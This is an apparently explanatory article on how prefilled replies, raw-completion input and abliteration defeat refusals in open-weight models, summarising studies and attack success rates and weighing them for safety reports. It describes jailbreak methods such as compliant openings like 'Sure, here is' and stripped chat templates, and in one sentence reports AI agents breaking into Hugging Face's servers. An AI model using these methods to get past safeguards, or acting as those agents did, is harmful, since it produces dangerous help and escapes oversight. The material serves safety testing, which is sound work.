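# Testing open-weight models with prefilled replies and raw-completion inputs in safety reports

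## What a chat model reads, and who writes it when the weights are public

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download to run the model on their own machines. Examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss models, Alibaba's Qwen models, and the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on its developer's servers, and people can use it only through an app or a programming interface. Developers of both kinds publish safety reports, which are model cards, system cards or technical reports that give the results of their safety tests. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the model's safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, safety in tasks where the model uses tools, and a broad assessment of alignment.

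Much of this testing concerns refusals, the replies in which a model declines a harmful request. A tester can send such a request as an ordinary chat message, but someone who has downloaded the weights can also write the start of the model's reply, leave out the chat format on which the developer trained the model, or imitate the markers that separate one speaker from another. Refusals that hold in ordinary chat often fail under these inputs. Whether safety reports on open-weight models should routinely include results for such inputs is a question of testing policy, but it starts from the technical fact that the text a model reads differs a good deal from the conversation on the screen.

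### A conversation as one string

*Chat templates*, a developer guide from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explains that every language model of the type used for chat continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not its developer trained it for chat. A token is a unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a character, and each has a number in the model's vocabulary. Qwen's documentation separates regular tokens, which represent text, from control tokens, which have a function. A control token is a reserved vocabulary item, such as an end-of-turn marker, that ordinary text is not meant to produce.

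Given a sequence, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until a stop token comes up. If x is the input and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Every token already in place therefore shifts the odds for the next one, and the formula has no term for who put it there.

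Developers build a chat model in two stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues documents. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, then uses examples made of messages, each with a role: system for general instructions, user for the person, and assistant for the model. The chat template, a fixed pattern of text and control tokens, wraps these messages into the single sequence that the model reads. Role markers in the template indicate who is speaking.

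Suppose a person types "What is 2 + 2?" into a chat window and sees the answer "2 + 2 = 4." In the format that OpenAI documents for gpt-oss, the model receives a control token that opens a message, the word "user", a control token that ends this header, the question, and an end-of-turn token. The input then ends with a second opening token and the word "assistant", which together form the open assistant turn. The model continues from there. It writes a label for its working notes and a remark that this is simple arithmetic, then a second assistant message with the answer, then a stop token. The chat software displays only the answer.

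OpenAI also prints this output as the 36 numbers the model produces. Eight of them are the visible answer: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13, where 17 is the digit 2. Seven are control tokens, all numbered above 200,000, and most of the rest are the working notes, which go in a marked section called the reasoning stage. OpenAI warns developers against showing this section to users, because it did not train the model to the same safety standards there as in the final answer.

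Without the tokens that open the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, according to Hugging Face, though some models, such as Llama, need no special tokens there. Templates can differ even between models built on the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers, for example, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Testers therefore need to know a model's template to test it in its intended format, and developers have not always made this easy. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) examined eight openly available models of that period and found that only four had papers describing the fine-tuning template. Five of the eight included a template configuration in the download.

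### Refusals as trained behaviour

Base models have little tendency to refuse requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), they generally answered harmful requests more often than the safety-trained chat models built from them. Developers add refusals afterwards. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the larger companies use many workers to instruct the models when and how to refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a typical refusal used in training into a refusal statement and a rationale that explains it, and finds that the statement itself contributes to false refusals, where a model turns down a harmless question.

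Chat models often begin their refusals with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful test requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

Refusal behaviour is stored in the weights, and researchers can transfer it between models. In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers copied blocks of weights from safety-trained models into the matching models without that training, and the refusals transferred too. Most of the effect came from the MLP layers, which process each position in the sequence separately, and little came from the attention layers, which carry information between positions. The study covers only two pairs of models, and copying more blocks sometimes made refusals rarer.

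Lin and colleagues point out that developers fine-tune models for safety inside each model's own template, so most of the examples that teach refusal have the same markers around them. Refusal should therefore be most dependable on input that looks like those examples. How far it extends to other input depends on the model and can only be determined by testing.

### Who writes each part

In a hosted chat product, such as the Claude or ChatGPT app, the user writes only their own messages. The company supplies the system instructions and the template, and the model writes every assistant turn.

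A developer API, the interface through which programmers send requests to a hosted model, lets them write more of the model's input. Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes a request containing a list of messages with roles and, optionally, a system prompt. The list includes earlier assistant turns, so the developer controls what the model reads as its own past replies. Anthropic's servers do the rest of the formatting.

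Providers differ on whether developers can write the start of the model's reply. If the last message in the list is the assistant's, some models continue it, but Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* documents a feature for continuing such a message, with an example that starts the reply with the opening of a Python code block to force the model to output code. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* describes the same feature for a hosted Qwen model.

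Providers also differ in how much control they give developers over a model's reasoning text. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to API users as encrypted blocks, and for some accounts it rejects a request if the text before an earlier reasoning block has changed. DeepSeek's Chat Completions API has a beta field where developers can supply the reasoning text.

None of these limits apply when the model runs on the user's own machine. Ollama, a program for running models locally, has a "raw" option that passes text to the model without a template, and anyone who writes their own software for gpt-oss has to assemble the whole input string anyway.

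| Part of the string | Hosted chat product | Developer API | User's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Company | Developer | User |
| User's message | User | Developer, often passing on a customer's text | User |
| Earlier assistant turns | Model | Developer, who sends the history back | User |
| Role markers and control tokens | Company's software | Provider's software | User |
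| Reasoning stage | Model | Model, or developer where the provider allows it | Model or user |
| Start of the new reply | Model | Model, or developer where the provider allows it | Model or user |

With message access, a person writes the contents of messages and someone else's software builds the string the model reads. With full-string access, the person chooses every token in that string, including control tokens. Lin and colleagues left closed commercial models such as GPT-4 out of their study because they needed to alter the chat template.

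Downloading the weights guarantees full-string access, but a hosting company can also provide it. Cloudflare, which hosts models for other companies, has a setting that turns off the template and leaves the formatting to the customer. Hosted open-weight models still usually come with message access. For example, OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* tells companies that serve gpt-oss to convert their customers' messages into the right format themselves.

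### What a hosted service can add

A company that runs the model on its own servers can filter each request before it reaches the model and each reply before it reaches the user. The filter is usually a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into allowed and disallowed. Claude Fable 5.1 runs behind safety classifiers, and a declined request returns a refusal code and a category. Anthropic also requires 30 days of data retention for that model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

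None of this comes with a download. A developer could publish a classifier next to the weights, but users would decide whether to run it, and the developer cannot see what people ask a model on their own computers. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that for open-weight models the safeguards are "effectively meaningless". This is a fair description of the filters, but it goes too far for the trained refusals, which ship with the weights and may hold up well or badly depending on the input.

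Filters can also block legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because the guardrails on advanced closed models had blocked its reverse engineering as an apparent attack.

### The three inputs and the terms for measuring them

A prefill is text that someone other than the model places at the start of the assistant's turn, which the model continues as if it had written it. Raw completion means running a model on plain text without its chat template. Imitated role tokens are user text written to look like the template's role markers, so that part of one message appears to be a new turn by another speaker.

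The raw settings at Ollama and Cloudflare only switch off automatic formatting. A customer can still write out the correct template by hand, and Cloudflare tells customers to follow the model's expected format. Raw completion is the narrower case in which the input has no template.

To measure the effect of any of these inputs, a tester needs a baseline, which is the developer's own chat template with no prefill. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a substantively harmful answer under a stated condition. Despite its name, the rate is just as meaningful when nobody has tampered with anything. Lin and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to each of their models in the default template and recorded rates from 0% for the smallest Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models to 73% for Falcon-7B, so some open models of that time rarely refused even without tampering.

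Measured rates of harmful replies depend on how testers decide which replies are harmful. Lin and colleagues searched each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" and counted every reply without them as harmful. They checked 80 replies by hand and found that the rule had labeled 74 correctly. The rule takes little compute, but it counts a garbled or useless reply as harmful if it contains none of the phrases. Many testers therefore use a judge model, a second language model that reads each reply and labels it harmful or not. A judge can tell gibberish from instructions, but it also makes errors, and two testers with different judges may report different rates for the same replies.

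Abliteration, which is easily confused with the three inputs, means editing the weights to remove the internal direction that produces refusals. A direction here is a pattern across the numbers that the network passes from layer to layer. According to *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), Arditi and colleagues showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one such direction governs refusals across a range of chat models, and that erasing or amplifying it controls whether they comply with harmful requests. Later work found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, which suggests that a model can lose its refusals and still recognise harm.

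WXXI News counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in the spring of 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, and CBS News later found more than 8,000 search results for the word. Search results can include several copies of one model, so the number of distinct models is probably smaller. Abliteration changes a model's weights, but prefills, raw completion and imitated role tokens do not, so the developer can run all three on the same files it is about to publish.

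## Prefilled replies: how they work and what they do to refusals

A prefill leaves most of the chat input as the developer intended it. The template, the role markers and the user's request all stay in place, and the only addition is some text after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define this input with the same conditional probabilities that describe any reply. Someone else fixes the first k tokens, written ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and the model starts at token k + 1 with a draw from

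P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

where x is the formatted input, as before. Suppose the prefill is "Sure, here is". The model never draws the tokens where it would normally have written "I cannot", and everything it writes afterwards depends on an opening that sounds like agreement. It can still refuse at a later token, and models sometimes do, so a prefill lowers the odds of a refusal without ruling one out.

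### What counts as a prefill

People can also ask a model, in the user's turn, to start its answer with certain words. The model still generates its own first token, so it can ignore the instruction and refuse.

Inventing an earlier assistant turn is closer to prefilling. Programmers using an API can add an invented reply to the conversation history. The template then closes that reply with an end-of-turn token and opens a new assistant turn, where the model again generates the first token. Hugging Face documents an option that removes the closing token so that the model continues the last message. The closing token therefore determines whether the same invented text serves as a false history or as a prefill.

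Software can force a model to answer in JSON, a structured data format, in two ways. One is to prefill the start of the reply. In Hugging Face's example, the user asks for JSON, and the assistant's message already contains an opening brace and the first field name. The other is to rule out any candidate for the next token that would break the format. This method restricts the form of the whole reply without writing any of it, so it isn't prefilling.

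Resuming a reply that was cut off is the same operation as prefilling. A May 2026 code change to the server and browser page of llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, makes the page's Continue button use the existing prefill code. The only difference is that the model wrote the earlier text itself, and the input string has no record of that. Removing prefilling from such a program would therefore break its Continue button too.

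Prefilling also has ordinary uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for developers, recommended it for skipping preambles, enforcing JSON or XML output, and keeping Claude in character during role play. Newer Claude models such as Fable 5.1 no longer accept it, but it remains a standard feature of the software for open-weight models. A developer who releases weights should therefore expect users to prefill replies for harmless reasons.

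### Why refusals depend on the first few tokens

The main explanation for the effect is that refusal training changes a model's behaviour mostly at the start of its reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* calls this shallow safety alignment and supports the explanation with experiments on the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B.

In the first experiment, the researchers prefilled refusals into base models, which have had no safety training. They tested the models on the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. Without a prefill, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates dropped to 2.1% and 1.0%. Base models are trained on text that contains many refusals, so they usually continue a refusal once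 it has begun. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by raising the probability of a few opening words and changing little else.

To check whether developers' training had done this, the researchers compared each chat model with its base model, one token at a time. They wrote out harmful answers to the 330 requests and measured how far apart the two models' predictions were at each position in those answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

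D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log [P(y) / Q(y)]

Here P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to token y, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were very similar to the base model's.

The formula for the probability of a whole reply explains why this matters. Split a harmful answer into its opening and the rest:

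P(answer | x) = P(opening | x) × P(rest | x, opening)

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Training can make this product very small by shrinking only the first factor. As an illustration, if the opening has a probability of 0.001 and the rest has a probability of 0.6 once the opening is there, an ordinary user gets the harmful answer about six times in 10,000 attempts. A prefill supplies the opening, which raises the probability to 0.6.

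The study measured this effect by prefilling the first tokens of a harmful answer and letting Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. The attack success rate was close to zero without a prefill, 42.1% with 5 prefilled tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the rise came from the first five tokens. The rate leveled off well below 100%, so the model's safety training still had some effect after 40 tokens of a harmful answer.

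The usual training methods put little pressure on the later tokens of a reply. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers written by people, who don't naturally start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model receives rewards for replies it generates itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow.

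The same weakness appears without any prefill. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. Repeated sampling with varied settings, which sometimes produces an unusual opening by chance, got harmful answers to 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests. Some of the success of prefills could come from trying many times, so a fair test needs a baseline with the same number of attempts.

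### What happens inside the model

A prefill can make a model answer a harmful request even though the harm is still detectable in the model's internal numbers. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether prefills hide the harm in a request from the model, using four small chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as its input, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token of the input. Starting the reply with "Sure, here is" cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The probe gave the requests that the model now answered an average harm score of 0.975 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for the requests it had refused without a prefill.

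This result is partly true by design, as Kwon points out. A language model processes its input in order, so text added after the request can't change what the model has already computed about it. The probe does establish that the harm signal was strong before the added text, so the model answered a request it had computed to be harmful.

Kwon then looked for where the refusal breaks down within a window covering the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding the harm signal back into the model's activations throughout this window raised refusals to 41%. Adding it only in the first half raised them to 42%, while adding it only in the second half, at double strength, gave 6%. The decision therefore seems to depend on the first dozen or so tokens. Random changes of the same size also restored some refusals, around 14% in a related test, so only part of the effect came from the harm signal.

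Another experiment blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the prefill. Refusals rose by 21 percentage points, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere did not have this effect. Kwon ran the same test on a base model, which has no refusal training. Harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% when the blocked attention was elsewhere. Prefills therefore seem to work mostly because language models tend to continue the text they are given, in which case a prefill would not need to switch off any special safety mechanism.

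The experiments on internal mechanisms used very small models, and Kwon detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. Prefills also reduced refusals in larger models, from 98% to 24% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 100% to 15% in a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model. Kwon's results imply that a filter that checks only the user's request would work equally well with or without a prefill, though only on a hosted service.

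### The largest test so far

Vega and colleagues showed in 2023 that simple prefills worked on early open-weight models. Researchers then looked for stronger versions. Li and colleagues (2025), for example, used a second language model to refine the prefills, according to Struppek and colleagues. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that a simple, readable snippet was effective at the start of the output, whereas much earlier work had searched for complicated strings to put in the prompt. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prefills of 5 to 25 tokens had an average success rate of 49.6% across five models before the researchers applied their own training method.

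Most of these studies covered only a few models and one or two kinds of prefill. Struppek and colleagues at the non-profit research institute FAR.AI tested 50 open-weight models from six providers with 23 prefill strategies. A strategy is a type of opening, such as a generic agreement or an agreement that names the topic of the request. Each strategy had five variants for every request, for a total of 115 prefills per request.

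The researchers mainly used ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests that focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They tested each request with 115 prefills, so each model had to produce 20,585 replies. They repeated the tests on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests that also covers topics such as disinformation, hate and fraud.

Two judge models scored each reply. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard rated how much the reply would help with the harmful request on a scale from 0 to 5, with a score of at least 4 counting as harmful. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard gave a yes-or-no label. The main results count a reply as harmful only if both judges agree. Neither judge saw the prefill, so models were not scored on text the testers had written.

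The study reports two success rates, and counts a strategy as successful on a request if any of its five variants worked. The best-strategy rate is the share of requests on which the most successful of the 23 strategies worked, which represents someone who has found one good method and sticks to it. The any-strategy rate is the share of requests on which at least one of the 115 prefills worked, which represents someone who goes through the whole list. Suppose there are ten requests and two strategies, one that works on requests 1 to 6 and another that works on requests 5 to 9. The best-strategy rate is 60% and the any-strategy rate is 90%.

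For the baseline, the researchers sent each request 115 times without a prefill. They divided the replies into 23 groups of five and calculated both rates in the same way. Without this step, prefilled replies would have had many more chances to succeed than ordinary ones.

### Results by model and by strategy

Prefills worked on every model family in the study. Among six large, recent models, the rate for the best single strategy was over 90% for Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. It was 74% for GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and only about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. With all 23 strategies, the rate was close to 100% for nearly all of the models and 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

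The baselines varied much more. The 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests within 115 ordinary attempts, so prefills could raise the any-strategy measure only a little. Prefills made a large difference for Kimi K2 Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models, which refused most reliably in ordinary chat.

The table shows ClearHarm results for some of the models. A reply counts only if both judges found it harmful. The columns for five attempts show the best of the 23 groups or strategies.

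| Model and place of the prefill | No prefill, 5 attempts | No prefill, 115 attempts | Best strategy, 5 attempts | All strategies, 115 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, start of reply | 23.5% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, start of reply | 27.4% | 49.7% | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, start of reply | 44.1% | 81.0% | 88.3% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025 update), final answer without reasoning | 7.8% | 14.0% | 66.5% | 93.9% |
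| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning stage | 0.6% | 0.6% | 17.3% | 25.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, final answer without reasoning | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |

With five attempts per request, the best prefill strategy raised the share of requests that Llama 3.1 405B answered harmfully from 23.5% to 91.1%. With 115 attempts the gap was smaller, because repeated attempts without a prefill already produced harmful answers to two thirds of the requests. Reporting only the any-strategy rate would make the effect of prefills on this model look modest, and omitting the baseline would attribute to prefills harmful answers that the model would have produced anyway.

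Larger models were not generally more resistant to prefills. Among the Llama 3.1 chat models, size helped in ordinary chat. Across 115 attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 93.3% of the requests and the 405-billion-parameter model to 67.0%. With prefills, the rates were 98.3% and 97.2%. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, the larger models did worse than the smaller ones. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters was slightly more robust than one with 32 billion. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the smaller model's mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token, might be the reason.

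The choice of prefill strongly affected the success rate. Averaged across the six models, generic openers like "Sure, I can help you with that" worked on 19.6% of requests, and openers that named the topic of the request worked on 47.1%. The three strongest strategies were more elaborate and averaged 73.7%, 67.5% and 67.3%, while strategies that scrambled the text did poorly. Results also varied widely between models. One of the three strongest strategies worked on 92.2% of requests for one model and 30.2% for another.

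Kwon's test with "Sure, here is" gives a different impression from the 19.6% in the larger study, probably in part because the models and scoring differed. Kwon used small models and counted nearly any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, whereas the larger study used recent large models and counted a reply only if two judges found that it gave substantial help. A developer who tests a new model with one stock opener could get a low success rate even if the model complies after a slightly more specific opener.

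### Prefilling the reasoning stage

If a model has a reasoning stage, a tester can put the prefill there or in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues placed it at the start of the reasoning in their main tests. With DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, successful prefills usually produced harmful text in the reasoning, and the model often then refused in its final answer. The researchers counted these replies as harmful because the reasoning was typically well organised, with step-by-step instructions or working code.

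For open-weight models, it is right to count a reply as harmful when its reasoning contains harmful instructions, even if the final answer is a refusal, because someone who runs the model on their own computer can read all of its output. In a hosted product that hides the reasoning, the user would see only the refusal. A judge model that received only the final answer would also label the reply safe, and the developer could publish a low attack success rate for a model that had written out the instructions in full.

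By contrast, when the prefill was in the reasoning stage of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the any-strategy rate was only 25%. The model usually added a short explanation of why the request was not allowed and then refused. When the prefill was in the final answer and the model did no reasoning first, the rate was at least 99% for both this model and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. A safety report could truthfully give either number as gpt-oss-120b's prefill result, and readers would draw opposite conclusions from the two.

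Part of the increase came from the missing reasoning stage. Even without a prefill, gpt-oss-120b gave harmful answers in 29.6% of 115 attempts when it answered without reasoning, compared with 0.6% in its normal format, so the reasoning stage apparently contributes to its refusals. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, with a harmful rate without a prefill of 83% in its normal format and 14.0% without reasoning, most likely because so much of its harmful text appears in its reasoning. Testers therefore can't assume that a reasoning stage makes a model safer, and they need a separate baseline for each format to tell the effect of the prefill from the effect of the format.

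The 25% figure also depends on the rule that both judges must agree. On the same replies, the any-strategy rate was 40.2% with gpt-oss-safeguard alone and 84.4% with Qwen3Guard alone. In the baseline without a prefill, Qwen3Guard flagged 46.9% of requests and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 7.8%. Much of the gap may arise because gpt-oss-safeguard counts only substantial help, while Qwen3Guard counts any harmful content, and gpt-oss-120b often writes about a harmful topic while explaining its refusal. When the prefill was in the final answer, the judges agreed almost completely, and the rate was 100% with either one.

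Prefills written for a particular model worked better than general ones. A prefill designed for gpt-oss-120b reached 92.2%, about the same as the best general strategy, but with longer and more detailed answers. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored prefill raised the rate to 54.8%, and a further variation raised it to 83.8%. The researchers write that they did little tuning on the gpt-oss prefill. The 75% any-strategy rate for Qwen3-Next Thinking is therefore better read as a measure of general prefills than as a limit on what a determined user could achieve.

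### How good the answers are

A model that complies after a prefill might still answer poorly. To measure how much prefills reduce a model's ability, Struppek and colleagues prefilled replies to harmless questions from MATH-500, a set of math problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They tested gpt-oss-120b and the two Qwen3-Next models.

Prefills greatly lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy when it answered without reasoning. It solved 96.2% of the mathematics problems in its normal format, and almost all prefill strategies lowered this by 10 to 54 percentage points. The three strategies that worked best on harmful requests lowered it by 17.4, 37.7 and 33.9 points. Accuracy on GPQA fell by 14.8 points on average. The prefill designed for this model lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points on mathematics and 4.1 on GPQA. The Qwen3-Next models, which kept their reasoning, lost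 little or no accuracy on mathematics with most strategies, although a few strategies lowered their GPQA scores.

How much this matters depends on the request. The researchers argue that many harmful requests call for factual knowledge more than reasoning, so a model that has lost some of its mathematical ability could still give a dangerous answer. That is plausible for the requests they tested, but less clear for help with a long technical project, which they did not test.

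The researchers also compared prefilled models with abliterated ones. Given five attempts per request and no prefill, the abliterated version of Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to 78.2% of requests, Qwen3-Next Instruct to 91.6% and gpt-oss-120b to 98.3%. These rates are close to those of the unedited models with all 23 strategies.

GPT-5.2 then compared pairs of harmful answers from the prefilled and abliterated models for clarity, completeness and depth. It chose the prefilled model's answer in 86.9% of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but the abliterated model's in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The researchers call this comparison preliminary, and it may be biased because they picked each side's best answer to each request from up to 115 prefilled replies but only five abliterated ones.

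For gpt-oss-120b, prefills gave answers at least as good as those from an abliterated model, and they require no edited copy of the model. For Qwen3-Next, the abliterated model does seem to give better answers. These results are relevant to a common objection to testing prefills, that anyone who wants an uncensored model can download an abliterated one.

### Limits of the study

The harmful requests in the main tests are mostly general, information-seeking questions. Struppek and colleagues expect prefills to work on specialised technical requests too, but they didn't test any and note that success rates and answer quality might differ.

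They also relied on judge models for all their success rates. A manual check found a few errors in both directions, which didn't seem to affect the overall trends. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, because this would take expert knowledge in sensitive fields. The researchers assume most are largely correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. The losses on MATH-500 give some reason to doubt this for gpt-oss-120b when it answers without reasoning.

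For DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the researchers ran compressed copies that store each weight with fewer bits, so these results may not exactly match those of the full versions. They left some kinds of prefill for later work, including a second prefill after the model has refused and prefills combined with manipulated prompts. Both could raise the rates, mainly for the few models, such as Qwen3-Next Thinking, that still resisted some of the general strategies.

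## Raw completion: input without the chat template

A prefill adds text to a complete chat template, while raw completion omits the template, so the model receives plain text with no control tokens and no marker of whose turn it is. Testers can also use partial templates, which fall between the default condition and raw completion, by deleting only some of the markers. Any of these inputs can also occur by accident, for example when a programmer forgets the formatting step and passes text straight to a downloaded model.

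### From the full template to the bare request

A tester can give a Llama 3 model the harmless question "What percussion instruments are easy to learn?" in several formats. In the default condition, the model reads a start-of-text token, a system message, a user role marker, the question, an end-of-turn token and an assistant role marker. A second condition removes the start-of-text and end-of-turn tokens but keeps the role markers. Another removes the role markers, so nothing labels the user or the assistant. A plain non-chat format replaces the template with a sentence introducing an instruction, the question under the heading "Instruction", and the heading "Response" with nothing under it. The bare request is the question alone. The plain format and the bare request both count as raw completion because neither contains any part of the template.

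Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, ran HarmBench, a set of harmful test requests, across this whole sequence. They had another language model write five requests for each of the 320 behaviours in HarmBench's test split, 1,600 in all, and labeled the replies with the benchmark's classifier. The table gives the attack success rates for three small chat models as their developers released them.

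| Input | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat template | 12.2% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| No start or end-of-turn tokens | 16.4% | 15.7% | 32.4% |
| No role markers | 22.3% | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| Plain non-chat format | 35.4% | 17.8% | 33.9% |
| Bare request | 35.7% | 14.5% | 32.1% |

Llama's rate nearly triples when the full template is replaced by the bare request. Qwen's rate is highest when only the role markers are missing, so testing only the bare request would miss that model's weakest point. Gemma's bare-request rate is only three points above its baseline, which could be chance. On SORRY-Bench, a second set of harmful requests with its own judge model, switching from the chat template to the plain format raised the three models' rates by 4 to 9 points.

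These figures are a by-product of a study of knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Budathoki and colleagues distilled the three models above from larger models in the same families on about 11,400 harmless instruction examples, once with the examples in the chat template and once in the plain format. Distillation weakened refusals, generally more so when the examples were in the chat template. In ordinary chat, Llama's HarmBench rate rose from 12.2% to 39.8% after distillation in the chat template and to 29.8% after distillation in the plain format.

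The researchers then tested whether some part of the template was responsible for this damage by removing parts and comparing each distilled model with its original under the same input. Without the start and end-of-turn tokens, the models distilled in the chat template were still 6 to 9 points worse than the originals. Without role markers, Gemma was 8 points worse, Llama 2 points worse, and Qwen 3 points better. They concluded that no single component explains the damage across the three families. This conclusion is about the effect of distillation and doesn't explain why refusals fail when a template is missing. The original models' rates do suggest that no single component explains those failures either, since Llama is at its worst without any template and Qwen is at its worst without role markers.

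The study's advice is to distil in the plain format and deploy in the chat template. This suits a company that hosts the model, but users of an open-weight model can choose the format themselves. After the Gemma student was distilled in the plain format, its rate in ordinary chat was 14.3%, close to the original's 11.6%. In the plain format, its rate was 34.8%, against 17.8% for the original. A safety report with results only from ordinary chat would have shown an almost unchanged model.

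Individual figures in these tables need some caution. The Llama student's 29.8% after plain-format distillation fell to about 12.5% when the researchers used either of two other training objectives, and the paper reports two different SORRY-Bench scores, 28.7% and 17.8%, for one fine-tuned Gemma model. The rise in the original Llama and Qwen models is large enough that errors of a few points would not erase it.

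### Why refusals depend on the template

Developers teach refusals on examples wrapped in the template. If q is a request and T(q) is the same request inside the template, safety training raises

P(refusal | T(q))

and puts no direct pressure on P(refusal | q). Some of the training carries over to the bare request because the words are the same. But the bare request also looks like the text a model saw in pre-training, where a question on a page might come before an answer, another question, or a comment from a reader. A chat model without its template may therefore fall back on continuing the document, as a base model does.

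In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) took 50 harmful instructions, each paired with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, and compared the probability of that opening with and without the control tokens. Removing the control tokens multiplied the probability by about 10¹⁰. The starting probability is close to zero, so the opening can remain unlikely even after this increase. For example, a probability of one in a trillion would rise only to one in a hundred. Still, an increase this large means that refusal training has much less influence on the model's first words.

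Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, looked for where in the input a model's refusal is determined. They focused on the template tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply, which they call the template region. Template tokens that come before the request can't carry information about it. They studied six Llama, Gemma and Mistral chat models with up to 9 billion parameters, and paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens.

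They first measured attention. For each attention head, one of the many parallel units in an attention layer, they added up the weight that the last input position gives to a region and took the difference between harmful and harmless requests:

shift = weight on the region for harmful requests − weight for harmless requests

On harmful requests, some heads moved a good deal of their attention away from the request and onto the template region. Attention weights alone don't prove that the region drives the decision, so the researchers also ran an intervention. While the model processed a harmful request, they replaced its internal activations in one region with those from the harmless partner, and measured

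effect = P(model complies | harmful request, activations replaced) − P(model complies | harmful request)

Replacing the activations in the template region raised the probability of compliance more than replacing those in the request. In a further test, changing only the template region while the models were writing their replies led them to comply with unaltered requests.

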